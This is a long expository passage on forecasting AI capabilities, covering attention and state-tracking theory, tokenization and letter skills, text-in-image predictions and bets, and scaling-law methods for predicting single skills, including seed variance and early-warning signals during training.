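Later developers adopted the same remedy in hybrid models, which combine a few attention layers with many linear-attention layers. Linear-attention layers, which include designs like Mamba, have a fixed-size memory. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) lists three linear-attention layers per attention layer in Qwen3.5 and nine in IBM's Granite 4.0.

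For *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models to find out how much attention a hybrid model needs. At 1.3 billion parameters, models without attention layers scored between about 0.1 and 0.35 on recall tests, compared with about 0.42 for a transformer. With one attention layer for every three linear layers, most designs matched or nearly matched the transformer. Scores on general language tests hardly changed with the proportion of attention layers.

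There were two exceptions. Models with 340 million parameters recalled so little that Wang and colleagues left them out of the comparison, so the right design didn't help until the model was large enough. Recall also stayed close to zero in RetNet, a design whose memory fades at a fixed rate, even after they added attention.

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found that attention layers depend on the layers around them. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. When they cut the model off at later and later layers, recall stayed at chance until they included one particular attention layer, then jumped to two thirds of its full level. General knowledge improved gradually with depth.

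The linear layers just before that attention layer determined what it searched for. When Zeng and colleagues copied the output of those layers from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, the model answered the question from the first prompt in 99% of cases. Removing the earliest group of linear layers reduced accuracy to 1%, even with every attention layer still in place. A forecaster should therefore ask both what a new component does and whether the rest of the model can use it.

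### Why continuing a pattern takes two layers

One layer of attention alone is also not enough to form an induction head, a circuit that continues a repeated pattern, so that after A B … A it predicts B. In a single layer, the second A can find the first A, but that position holds no information about what came next. The position of B holds the answer, but its key doesn't indicate that A came before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the standard account, in which a first layer adds this information at B's position and a second layer uses it to find B. The marking step that Olsson and colleagues built into their one-layer models served the same function as the first layer.

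*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) turns the explanation into a proof. It shows that a one-layer transformer can continue patterns only if the number of attention heads, multiplied by the length of the vectors and the bits of precision, grows in proportion to the length of the text. In the proof, Alice knows a list of *k* bits, and Bob knows which one he needs. If only Alice can send a message, and she doesn't know Bob's choice, she must send at least *k* bits. The list affects the transformer's final prediction only through a weighted average in each head, so if the transformer could continue patterns, Alice could send those averages instead. Together, the averages must therefore take up at least *k* bits.

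The result is slightly weaker than the paper's title suggests, because a very large one-layer model could still do the task on short texts. A two-layer model can do the task on longer texts without more heads or longer vectors, and its precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

A second layer makes the skill practical but doesn't determine when it will appear. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) reports that models acquired induction heads abruptly during training. The shift didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it developed in the same way in some small models trained on different data.

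### Keeping track of changes

Suppose five people each hold a different coin and trade in pairs. To work out who holds which coin at the end, you have to apply every trade in order. This is called state tracking, and following a chess game or the variables in a computer program is a similar problem. Older recurrent neural networks, which update a memory after each token, can do it easily. Mamba also updates a memory, so researchers had hoped it would share this advantage over transformers.

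Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that it doesn't, under certain assumptions. A state-space layer updates its memory *h* with each input *x* by the rule

*h*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *B*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

In Mamba, the matrix *A*ᵢ only rescales each number in the memory separately. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore combine any number of these updates in parallel, and such a circuit can also do a transformer's computation. Most complexity theorists believe that no circuit of this kind can combine arbitrary sequences of trades among five people. If they are right, neither design can solve this problem for inputs of every length with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision.

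Merrill and colleagues also identified a remedy: letting the input determine the whole matrix, so that an update can move information between the numbers in the memory. Their experiments agreed with the theory. One layer of the modified design was enough for every length they tested, as was one layer of an older recurrent network. Transformers and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. Both models also needed more layers on an easier problem that the proof didn't rule out, so a model won't necessarily learn a skill just because no proof rules it out.

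An even smaller change, allowing negative multipliers, was enough for parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A model can do this by storing one number, *h*, and replacing it with 1 − *h* at each 1, so that *h* alternates between 0 and 1. This requires multiplying *h* by −1, but Mamba allowed only multipliers between 0 and 1. With those, a long run of ones makes *h* settle at one value or keep growing, and with limited precision the model eventually can't distinguish odd counts from even ones.

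Earlier theorists had proved this for designs like Mamba but hadn't tested whether negative multipliers would help in practice. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extended the proof to other designs and ran that test in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. They trained models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. Each score in the table is the best of three runs, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The arithmetic task involves sums that wrap around like the hours on a clock.

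| Model | Multipliers | Parity | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

The theory also helps explain why Mamba improved so much less at arithmetic. Negative multipliers let a memory alternate between two values, but tasks such as counting modulo 3 require updates that mix the numbers in the memory. DeltaNet's updates can mix them, but Mamba's can't.

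The change added no computation. In models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, it left general language performance about the same and made DeltaNet better at predicting code and mathematics. Someone who watched only the general scores would have missed the new skill.

### How strong are these predictions?

Of these cases, the parity result is the closest to an ideal conditional forecast. Theorists identified the obstacle and the change that would remove it, and in the experiment that change raised the score from chance to perfect. Unlike the proof about trades among five people, the parity proof and the counting argument for copying don't depend on an unproved conjecture. The counting argument applies to every model with a fixed memory, but it sets only an upper limit on how much such a model can copy. Predictions about arithmetic were less certain because they rested on a suspected mechanism,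 whose effect larger models could partly overcome.

Even when a proof shows that a design can perform a task, training may not find the solution. Grazzi and colleagues therefore still needed their experiment after the mathematics was clear.

The limits on state tracking and one-layer attention apply to what a model can compute before it produces its next token. A transformer that writes down who holds which coin after every trade only has to apply one trade at a time, so it can follow a much longer sequence. A forecaster who assumed that the proof also limited finished products would have been wrong about models that reason in writing.

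Written notes are less helpful when the limit is memory. A fixed-memory model stores its notes in the same state as everything else, and it can't write down details it has already lost. It could succeed if it processed the text again after the question, or if a program searched the text.

Programs can also add or copy long numbers exactly, but the model may first have to copy the numbers into the program. A random 100-digit number takes about 332 bits to store, which fits easily in a state with 1,000 32-bit numbers. A long enough list of 100-digit numbers would not fit, and the program would then have to read the list from a file.

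## Did anyone predict these gains, and how well?

Well before these skills arrived, several people had explained why AI models lacked them. Fewer said what would fix the problem, and hardly anyone gave a date or a probability. The explanations, proposed fixes and dates therefore need separate scores.

### Rhymes, anagrams and GPT-3's tokens

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users in 2020, the essayist Gwern Branwen tested it on poetry and jokes. It wrote convincing parodies, but its rhymes and puns had improved much less since GPT-2 than its other writing had. Branwen blamed byte-pair encoding (BPE), which can give two words that sound alike entirely different tokens, so the model has to learn each rhyme separately. A tweet from 24 July 2020 summarises this explanation, so he had published it more than two years before Liu and colleagues released their experiments.

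Branwen's diagnosis led to testable predictions. Clever prompts would not make GPT-3 rhyme fluently on unfamiliar words, larger models would bring only minor improvements, and showing the model the letters should help. When he put spaces between the letters of anagrams, which gave each letter its own token, GPT-3 seemed to solve them considerably better. Adding commas to long numbers also helped, an effect that Singh and Strouse later measured carefully. But GPT-3 still didn't rhyme fluently when he spelled out the sounds in the International Phonetic Alphabet, possibly because it knew too little of that alphabet.

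Branwen has kept revising his essay, so it is hard to tell when he proposed each remedy. One was to switch to characters or bytes once models could process longer texts without much computation. Models can now process far longer texts, but the leading ones still used subword tokens in December 2025. He also suggested splitting words in varied ways during training, or supplying perhaps 1% of the text as single characters. Later experiments support this idea. Random splitting helped the small models of Sims and colleagues, and a few letter exercises helped Olmo 3.

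A forum discussion from 2021 or later contains a more specific prediction. One user thought that a competitor to GPT-3 had fixed a critical weakness by using a larger vocabulary. Another replied that longer tokens would not help with spelling, rhyme or addition and might make them worse, because they hide more characters. The reply was right about the mechanism, because Cosma and colleagues found in experiments that models with larger vocabularies learned letter skills later. Those experiments don't show how the competitor's product performed, since it may have differed from GPT-3 in many other ways.

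Around 2023, another forum commenter explained that BPE had been a quick engineering choice and that OpenAI had not replaced it because better poetry would earn the company little money. OpenAI had changed its tokenizer for Codex, its programming model, because paying customers cared about fitting more code into the input. The commenter said people generally expected GPT-4, GPT-5 or some later system to adopt new tokenization or byte-level input for other reasons, which would end the letter problems, and thought they were probably right. Letter errors did become rarer, but mostly because models learned to reason step by step, write code or practise letter tasks, so the commenter was more accurate about the incentives than about the remedy.

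### Predictions about text in pictures

In late 2021 the blogger nostalgebraist built a small image generator that could write arbitrary text. It was the first to do so, as far as nostalgebraist knew, according to *frank's image generation model, explained*. DALL-E 2's failure to write legible text a few months later therefore couldn't mean that the task was impossible for image generators in general, or that it required a huge model.

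In spring 2022, the LessWrong user Swimmer963 tried DALL-E 2 and reported in *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* that it could consistently spell "STOP" on a stop sign and almost nothing else. But its letter sequences looked more like English than like random letters, so Swimmer963 guessed that "just scaling it up some" would eventually be enough to fix its spelling. Parti, which could write short signs at 20 billion parameters, soon gave this guess some support. Because the prediction included no date or model size, it was almost impossible to prove wrong.

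Branwen's reply, *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, was more useful because it proposed a way to choose between two explanations. DALL-E 2's developers had blamed its poor writing on the CLIP embedding and, to a lesser extent, BPE. Branwen added that OpenAI might have trained it on licensed commercial pictures, few of which contained text. OpenAI had made DALL-E 2 by adding the CLIP embedding step, called unCLIP, to an earlier generator, GLIDE. GLIDE on its own should therefore write much better if unCLIP was the problem, but about as badly if the training data was.

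As far as Branwen knew, users could not run this test because OpenAI gave them no way to bypass unCLIP. The test also would not have shown whether tokenization was to blame, because GLIDE read its prompts as tokens too.

Branwen proposed a different remedy for each explanation. If the data lacked text, OpenAI could paste random words in random fonts onto random pictures and train on the results. Glyph-ByT5 and Qwen-Image later used more refined versions of this idea. If unCLIP was at fault, users could bypass it or OpenAI could improve it, and large enough models might not need it. He also expected an existing language model to work far better than CLIP's small text encoder, though he was mainly discussing complex scenes. Soon afterwards, Google published Imagen, which used an existing language model as its text encoder. Branwen took it as strong support for his view that DALL-E 2's problems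 could be solved without a new paradigm.

He was much less precise about timing. He wrote that the text problem might be easy to fix, or might have an obvious fix that nobody would implement for a long time, so any release date would have fit his forecast.

In a 2023 addition, Branwen wrote that two of his claims had become close to a consensus: that text in images was "simply a matter of scale", and that tokenization damaged it. These are compatible, because a larger model can infer spellings that its tokens hide. But in the original post he had called bad lettering a problem specific to DALL-E 2 and pointed out that much smaller systems wrote well. He had listed a lack of scaling as only one of several reasons for DALL-E 2's weaknesses. The addition therefore makes the original forecast look simpler than it was.

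The doubts of Liu and colleagues about teaching spelling with captioned pictures, from December 2022, also mattered less once synthetic pictures became cheap.

### A bet on following instructions

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a public bet about another weakness of DALL-E 2. It could draw all the objects in a prompt but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of a fox. Alexander guessed "a slightly better language model would solve most of" these problems and expected them to disappear after a few months of research. A commenter called Vitor disagreed and thought a real solution would need an internal model of the world and was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

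They bet $100 on five prompts, none of which asked for lettering. Alexander would win if an image generator could draw at least three of the scenes correctly by 1 June 2025, with ten attempts at each. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes the outcome.

| Date | System | Prompts passed, out of five | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Edwin Chen's team at the data company Surge AI |
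| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen's team |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 5 | Branwen, the agreed judge |

Alexander won the bet, but his original estimate of a few months was much too short. Imagen used a far larger language model than DALL-E 2's text encoder and still passed only one prompt, so a "slightly better" language model was not enough. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about GPT-4o to show whether its language model was the reason it succeeded.

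The rules also affected the apparent date of success. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reported that DALL-E 3 drew the cat in a top hat correctly nine times out of ten and the farmer with a red basketball only twice. Both counted as passes because the rule required only one correct picture in ten, so even a generator with a 10% chance of success per picture had a 65% chance of passing. The pictures were also difficult to judge. When Chen's team asked people to describe two disputed pictures, one person described the fox as floating next to the astronaut and another saw a cherry where the lipstick should have been.

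Alexander declared victory in September 2022, after counting three passes for Imagen. Chen's team disagreed, and Alexander agreed to wait. Without an outside judge, he might have recorded his forecast of "a few months" as correct.

### What the prediction markets expected

Prediction market users gave a 62% probability that Alexander would win the bet by the end of 2023, but he didn't. The Brier score of that forecast, its squared error, is 0.38, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50%. One question isn't enough to tell whether the forecasters were generally overconfident. In January 2024 Chen was "still confident" that someone would win the bet by 2025, which was roughly right, though he gave no probability.

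The Manifold prediction market *Midjourney can create correct text in images by 12/1/2023* (2023) opened in March 2023, when the image generator Midjourney spelled "Pizza" correctly on a neon sign in only one of 20 pictures. The market would resolve to "yes" if Midjourney got ten out of 20 right by 1 December. An undated trade moved the probability from 39% to 36%. When the market's creator retested Midjourney, it still scored one out of 20, and the market resolved to "no".

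By then other generators, including DALL-E 3, could write the word. Traders recalled Midjourney's founder saying that the company already had text working internally but had not decided whether to include it in the next version. Several argued that they had been betting on Midjourney's release schedule rather than on what image generators could do. Midjourney released a version that could write short text about three weeks after the deadline.

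Manifold's question *Will DALL-E 4 be able to generate an image* avoided part of this problem because it was about what DALL-E 3's successor could do, whenever it appeared. To pass, the model had to show the first ten words of a newspaper article without a mistake in at least 20 of 40 pictures. If errors are independent, that requires getting about 93% of words right. Traders put the probability of success at 61% at one point. GPT Image 2 scores 96% on LongText-Bench, a different test, which suggests that OpenAI has now roughly reached the required level.

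This question resembles a conditional forecast, but its condition is a product release rather than a change to a particular component, so a trader could be right for reasons unrelated to architecture or tokenization. The release was also uncertain. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release an image model better than DALL-E 3 in 2024?* resolved to "no", and OpenAI's next major image generator came out in March 2025.

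### Tasks that language models supposedly could not learn

Some people predicted that letter skills would stay out of reach. In February 2024, Lee and Lim argued in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (earlier titled "Tasks That Language Models Don't Learn") that models trained only on text miss how language looks and sounds. They compared such models to Mary, a scientist in a philosophical thought experiment who learns every fact about colour in a black-and-white room but has never seen red.

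The H-Test benchmark contains ten tasks with 200 questions each. The model sees 50 examples sorted into groups A and B, and must work out the rule to sort a new one. The rule might be whether a word is a palindrome or whether a sentence contains a capital letter in an odd place. People scored 100%, while most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. LLaMA 2's average score fell from 49.2% with 13 billion parameters to 44.8% with 70 billion.

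Newer models soon did much better. Claude 3 Opus averaged 76.2%, up from 62.2% for Claude 2, and GPT-4o averaged 75.0%, up from 52.3% for GPT-3.5. Lee and Lim included these results in a later version of the paper and said they could not explain them. They also noted that both newer models had been trained on images, so the original claim about text-only models did not cover them.

That exception makes the claim harder to test, because the leading models now learn from images as well as text. Vision also may not have caused the gains. Lee and Lim compared a language model with 34 billion parameters to LLaVA, a version of it that also processes images. The average score rose from 30.7% to 54.9%, which is about chance. The increase probably occurred because LLaVA was better at following instructions.

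They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples of each task, and its scores did not change significantly. So neither adding vision nor adding spelling data produced the skill in these tests, but the tests weren't conclusive. LLaVA was built by adding vision to a finished language model, and a model trained on images from the start might behave differently. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and letter exercises did help Olmo 3 on other tasks.

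Forum critics argued that a skill can stay at chance until models reach a certain size, so the flat results did not rule out gains from scale. One critic also found that an open model's embeddings clearly distinguished capitalised tokens from lower-case ones. The model had at least some of the information needed for the capital-letter task, so it may have failed to work out the rule or to apply it.

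Tokenization doesn't explain the whole pattern either. Older models also failed on tasks involving repeated words and full stops, even though a repeated word produces repeated tokens and a full stop is usually visible as a token.

The individual scores also test Branwen's prediction about rhyme. The column headings in the paper's comparison of old and new models seem to be in the wrong order, because the GPT-3.5 scores match those in another of its tables only if the tasks are in that table's order. GPT-4o's reported human-level performance on palindromes and spelled-out mathematics also fits that order. If it is correct, GPT-4o scored 94% on palindromes but only 56% on rhymes, compared with 57% for GPT-3.5, and Claude's rhyme score fell from 78.5% to 68.5%. As of 2024, whatever had improved the other tasks had not improved rhyming, much as Branwen had expected.

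A 75% average was also far from reliable. In early 2025, Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* reported that GPT-4o mixed up the first and second letters of words, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got the positions more or less right. The post advised caution about any AI answer that involved counting. That was good advice at the time, and later improvements would not change that, though they could disprove the claim that models cannot learn such tasks.

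### Scoring the record

The table includes the main statements from before the outcome was known.

| Date | Forecaster | Cause named | Remedy expected | Timing or probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Branwen on GPT-3 | BPE hides spelling and sound | Characters, bytes or varied splitting | None | Experiments supported the cause; leading models improved but kept subword tokens |
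| 2021 or later | Forum reply about a competitor | Longer tokens hide more letters | None; a larger vocabulary might do harm | None | Larger vocabularies delayed letter skills in a later experiment |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2's developers | CLIP embedding and BPE | None stated | None | Liu and colleagues confirmed that tokenization mattered |
| Spring 2022 | Swimmer963 in *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* | DALL-E 2's new structure | Some scaling | "Eventually" | Parti wrote short signs after scaling |
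| 2022 | Branwen in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work* | unCLIP, BPE or training data | Text-heavy data, a way around unCLIP, more scale | Either soon or after a long time | Synthetic text and larger encoders became common |
| June 2022 | Alexander | Weak language model | A slightly better one | A few months; bet on June 2025 | Three prompts passed after 30 months, five after 36 |
| June 2022 | Vitor | No internal model of the world | Something close to human-level AI | Not by June 2025 | He lost the bet |
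| December 2022 | Liu and colleagues | Encoders can't see letters | Character-aware encoders | None | The remedy worked, but so did synthetic pictures |
| About 2023 | Forum comment on later GPTs | BPE | New tokenization or byte-level input | "At some point" | Errors fell, mostly for other reasons |
| 2023 | Market users on Alexander's bet | None | None | 62% by the end of 2023 | No |
| 2023 | Manifold on Midjourney | None | None | 36% to 39% at one point | No; text arrived about three weeks late |
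| January 2024 | Chen | None | None | Confident of a win by 2025 | Alexander won in June 2025 |
| February 2024 | Lee and Lim | No experience of sight or sound | None within text-only training | None | Multimodal models improved sharply, for unknown reasons |

The diagnoses were the most accurate part of the predictions. Branwen and DALL-E 2's developers named tokenization as a cause before anyone had tested it properly, and controlled experiments later supported them. Branwen's 2022 post deserves less credit than his 2020 essay because it listed the embedding, the tokens and the data as possible causes, which leaves out few others.

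Predicted remedies tended to work when someone tried them, but developers often chose others. People who made forecasts about tokenization correctly identified an obstacle, but their main mistake was to assume that developers would remove it rather than work around it. Forecasts of dates were the weakest. Most people avoided giving any, and what Alexander expected to take a "few months" took more than two years.

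### Hindsight and selection

These cases make forecasting look easier than it is, because spelling and legible text became famous only after models had improved at them. Suppose researchers expected 20 design changes to give models a new skill, and five did. If people remember only those five, the researchers' diagnoses will look perfect, although only a quarter were right. Nobody has compiled a full list of such predictions for letter skills, so the real success rate is unknown.

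Several changes did not bring the hoped-for gains. Byte-level models such as EvaByte scored lower than an ordinary subword model on letter tasks, adding attention left RetNet's recall close to zero, and spelling information in the embeddings did not enable a model to write words backwards. Phonetic spelling did not make GPT-3 rhyme, and vision did not lift LLaVA above chance on H-Test. Lee and Lim had a reason to publish their failed attempts, which supported their thesis. Developers usually have no such reason to report a new component that does nothing, so the published record probably leaves out many failures.

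Predicting that AI will eventually acquire some missing skill also deserves little credit in a period when models improved at most things. Specific, surprising predictions are better evidence of foresight. In early 2022, few people who trusted scale would have guessed that a text encoder with a few hundred million parameters could convey spelling better than one with several billion. The tokenization diagnosis implied this, but none of the forecasters in the table stated it as a prediction before Liu and colleagues ran the experiment.

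## How well do forecasts based on scale predict a single skill?

Most of the forecasters in that record relied on judgement, and few gave a number. Researchers who forecast from scale can fit a curve to small models and extend it to larger ones, so anyone can later measure their errors. For a model's average loss, these errors are often tiny.

### Fitting a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and its training data. The most common form is

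*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The constants *A*, *B*, α and β describe how the loss falls as each of these grows. *E* is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data.

Researchers find the five constants by training a series of small models and choosing the values that best match the models' losses. The small models need careful tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations a rough law appeared, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately. Other people's laws are often hard to check, because most of the 50-odd papers that Li, Kudugunta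 and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* left out details needed to reproduce them.

A well-fitted scaling law can accurately predict the loss of models trained with far more computation than those used to fit it. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes such a law for models of particle-physics data. For five test models trained with up to 113 times as much computation as any model in the fit, the predicted losses were off by 0.26% on average.

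### Why a single task is harder

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a large body of text, so it mixes thousands of skills. If a model learns each skill abruptly but at a different time, the average can still fall smoothly. Averaging also hides a sudden gain in any one skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on letter counting, and a model suddenly learns to count, which cuts its loss on those tokens by 5 nats (the usual unit of loss). The average falls by 0.00005 nats, which is too small a change to notice.

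Forecasting one skill therefore requires modeling its test scores, which behave less regularly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data on how task scores relate to loss. The scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. Training after the main run adds more uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that teaching a model to follow instructions can shift its scores substantially with no change in pretraining computation.

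A skill is hardest to forecast when every small model scores zero on it, because there is no trend to extend. A smoother metric sometimes reveals a trend, and researchers published two other approaches in 2024.

### Borrowing other models' scores, and fine-tuning small ones

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families, without training any themselves. The scores came from standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Three combinations of these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and one of the three, which roughly measures general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Ruan and colleagues assumed that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into these abilities. This let them fit one S-shaped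 curve across all the families to predict performance on a given task from the abilities.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and used them to predict 30 stronger ones. The tasks came from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities and included unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction. With so many models, the apparent jumps were steep but smooth curves, and the forecasts were much more accurate than those based on computation alone. The published curves also remained accurate for models released afterwards, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

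The method still needs some models that score slightly above chance. Unscrambling words involves letters, but model families such as Llama, Qwen and Falcon all use subword tokens, so the test doesn't show whether the curves would fit a byte-level model.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tackled skills that no available model had shown. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes the skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker ones still. Snell and colleagues measured the pretraining loss *E* at which accuracy began to rise for different amounts of fine-tuning data *D*, and fitted the curve

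*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*

Extending this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning. This method was used to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would start to succeed on four tests, using only checkpoints (copies saved during training) of a model with 3 billion parameters. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the larger models actually began to succeed.

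However, the method could forecast only a short way ahead. Measured in computation, it worked up to 4.3 times ahead on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 3.9 times ahead on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the other two tests, it worked only about two times ahead. Snell and colleagues also cautioned that their curves might not transfer to a different architecture, such as a state-space model.

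Fine-tuning might give no warning of a sudden gain in a skill that tokenization blocks. In work by Sims and colleagues, ordinary subword models still did poorly on letter games after fine-tuning.

### Smaller errors in 2026

Forecasts for single tasks have since improved. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that learned from the training histories of many public models. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families and architectures absent from its training data. But it needs observations of the model it is forecasting, so it can't replace a forecast made before anyone has trained the new design.

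Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get a trend from models that score near zero. They made each problem easier by giving the model part of a worked solution. A model that solves almost nothing unaided may solve 10% of problems with half the solution, and its accuracy rises smoothly as the hint grows. Leaving aside limits that keep the curve between a floor and a ceiling, the formula is

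accuracy = σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃)

where σ is an S-shaped function, *C* the logarithm of the training computation and *H* the size of the hint. More help thus has the same kind of effect as more scale. To forecast a large model's unaided score, they fitted the formula to small models with hints and then set *H* to zero.

The most detailed test by van Adrichem and colleagues used Delphi, a series of language models trained with one recipe at many scales. In this test, the hint came from a stronger model, which had access to the solution and influenced the choice of each token. The small models solved at most about 2% of GSM8K problems unaided. Using results from these models, the researchers predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times more computation to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too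 low.

Across five model families and three tests, the median error fell from 21 points with the ordinary method to 4.3 with the hinted forecast. The ordinary method sometimes failed badly. For example, based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score near 100% on a mathematics competition, but the true score was 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

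This is strong evidence that scale can predict a single skill, even one that small models seem to lack. But it applies within one model family and depends on hints and scale being interchangeable, which might not hold for letter counting. A worked solution that spells out "strawberry" supplies the letters, while a larger subword model would still have to infer them.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also found that they needed several training runs at each scale. When most scales had only the original run, the average error on Delphi was 10.2 points. Adding runs that differed only in their random seed reduced it to 3.3 points.

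### The same model, trained again

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each of several sizes, changing only the seed, the number that sets a model's random starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers and others mostly couldn't, with few in between.

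As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched suddenly from failure to success. If the chance of success rises from 40% at one size to 60% at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size may well see a failure followed by a success, and mistake the larger size for a threshold. The jump between those two models is real, but with different random seeds it could appear at a different size.

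Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 in 80 different ways, then continued training each copy on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up a tenth of the data, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A version with 1.5 billion parameters didn't split under the same conditions. The experiment therefore mainly shows that chance affects whether a model learns an answer format, which is a much simpler skill than knowing the answers.

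The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the MMLU answers, so it wasn't an artefact of strict scoring. The ordinary training losses of the same 80 copies formed a single smooth peak. Two runs can therefore have similar training loss, the measure that scaling laws predict best, and still differ in a particular skill.

Chance also affects when a model learns a skill. For *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. At each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), they followed ten models, each trained from a different random seed. In one task, the model saw a string of characters, then the same string without its last character, which it had to supply. All ten models learned to do this at both 160 and 410 million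 parameters, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely among models of the same size.

To find out what had changed inside a model, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the one just before it. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head separately computes how much each token draws on earlier ones. The researchers recorded this pattern for every head as the later checkpoint processed the prompt. They then ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing only one head's pattern at a time with its later one. This showed which heads raised the probability of the right answer most. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 such heads together recovered most of the missing skill.

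The earlier checkpoint could evidently already do the rest of the task, and mainly wasn't attending to the right places. The patch brought the skill forward by only one checkpoint, usually 1,000 training steps, and it required patterns from a model that had already succeeded, so it can diagnose the obstacle but not forecast the gain. The models were also small and the skills elementary, and the timing varied even between prompts for the same task.

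### A circuit that forms before the skill

If a skill depends on a component that forms earlier, watching for that component might give advance warning of the skill. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. Induction needs a head that attends to the previous token, so Howe used the formation of that head as the warning sign. This single-author study was small in scale and used two-layer transformers and artificial languages.

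Across 30 models that differed only in their seed, induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, which was about 15% of the training time up to then. It also predicted almost perfectly which models would learn sooner. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning. Howe then fixed the forecast as a window of 300 steps and tested it on new models. It was right for all ten models with a wider network and less repetition in the data, and for nine of ten models in a new artificial language.

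An alarm is useful only if it doesn't go off when a model won't learn the skill. Howe tested this by training ten models on text without any repetition, from which they couldn't learn induction, and the alarm never went off. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. The head that attends to the previous token formed in all ten models that couldn't learn induction, causing a false alarm in each. Requiring an early improvement in the model's behaviour as well as the head removed these false alarms, and the combined signal still appeared well before the skill.

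Halving either the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) or the amount of data per step made the gap between the alarm and the skill about 2.3 times longer, so a fixed forecast of 975 steps would have been much too early. Howe found that the ratio of the two step counts was more stable, with induction appearing at about 1.19 times the number of steps at which the alarm went off. A forecast range based on this ratio was correct for all five models trained at a new learning rate.

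In separate experiments on recognising handwritten digits, Howe tuned monitors to avoid false alarms under the ordinary training recipe. The best monitor combined several signals and gave 10,400 steps of warning. Its warning time collapsed when Howe held the overall size of the network's weights at an unusual level, because the signals that had prevented false alarms no longer meant the same thing. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still worked but was more prone to false alarms.

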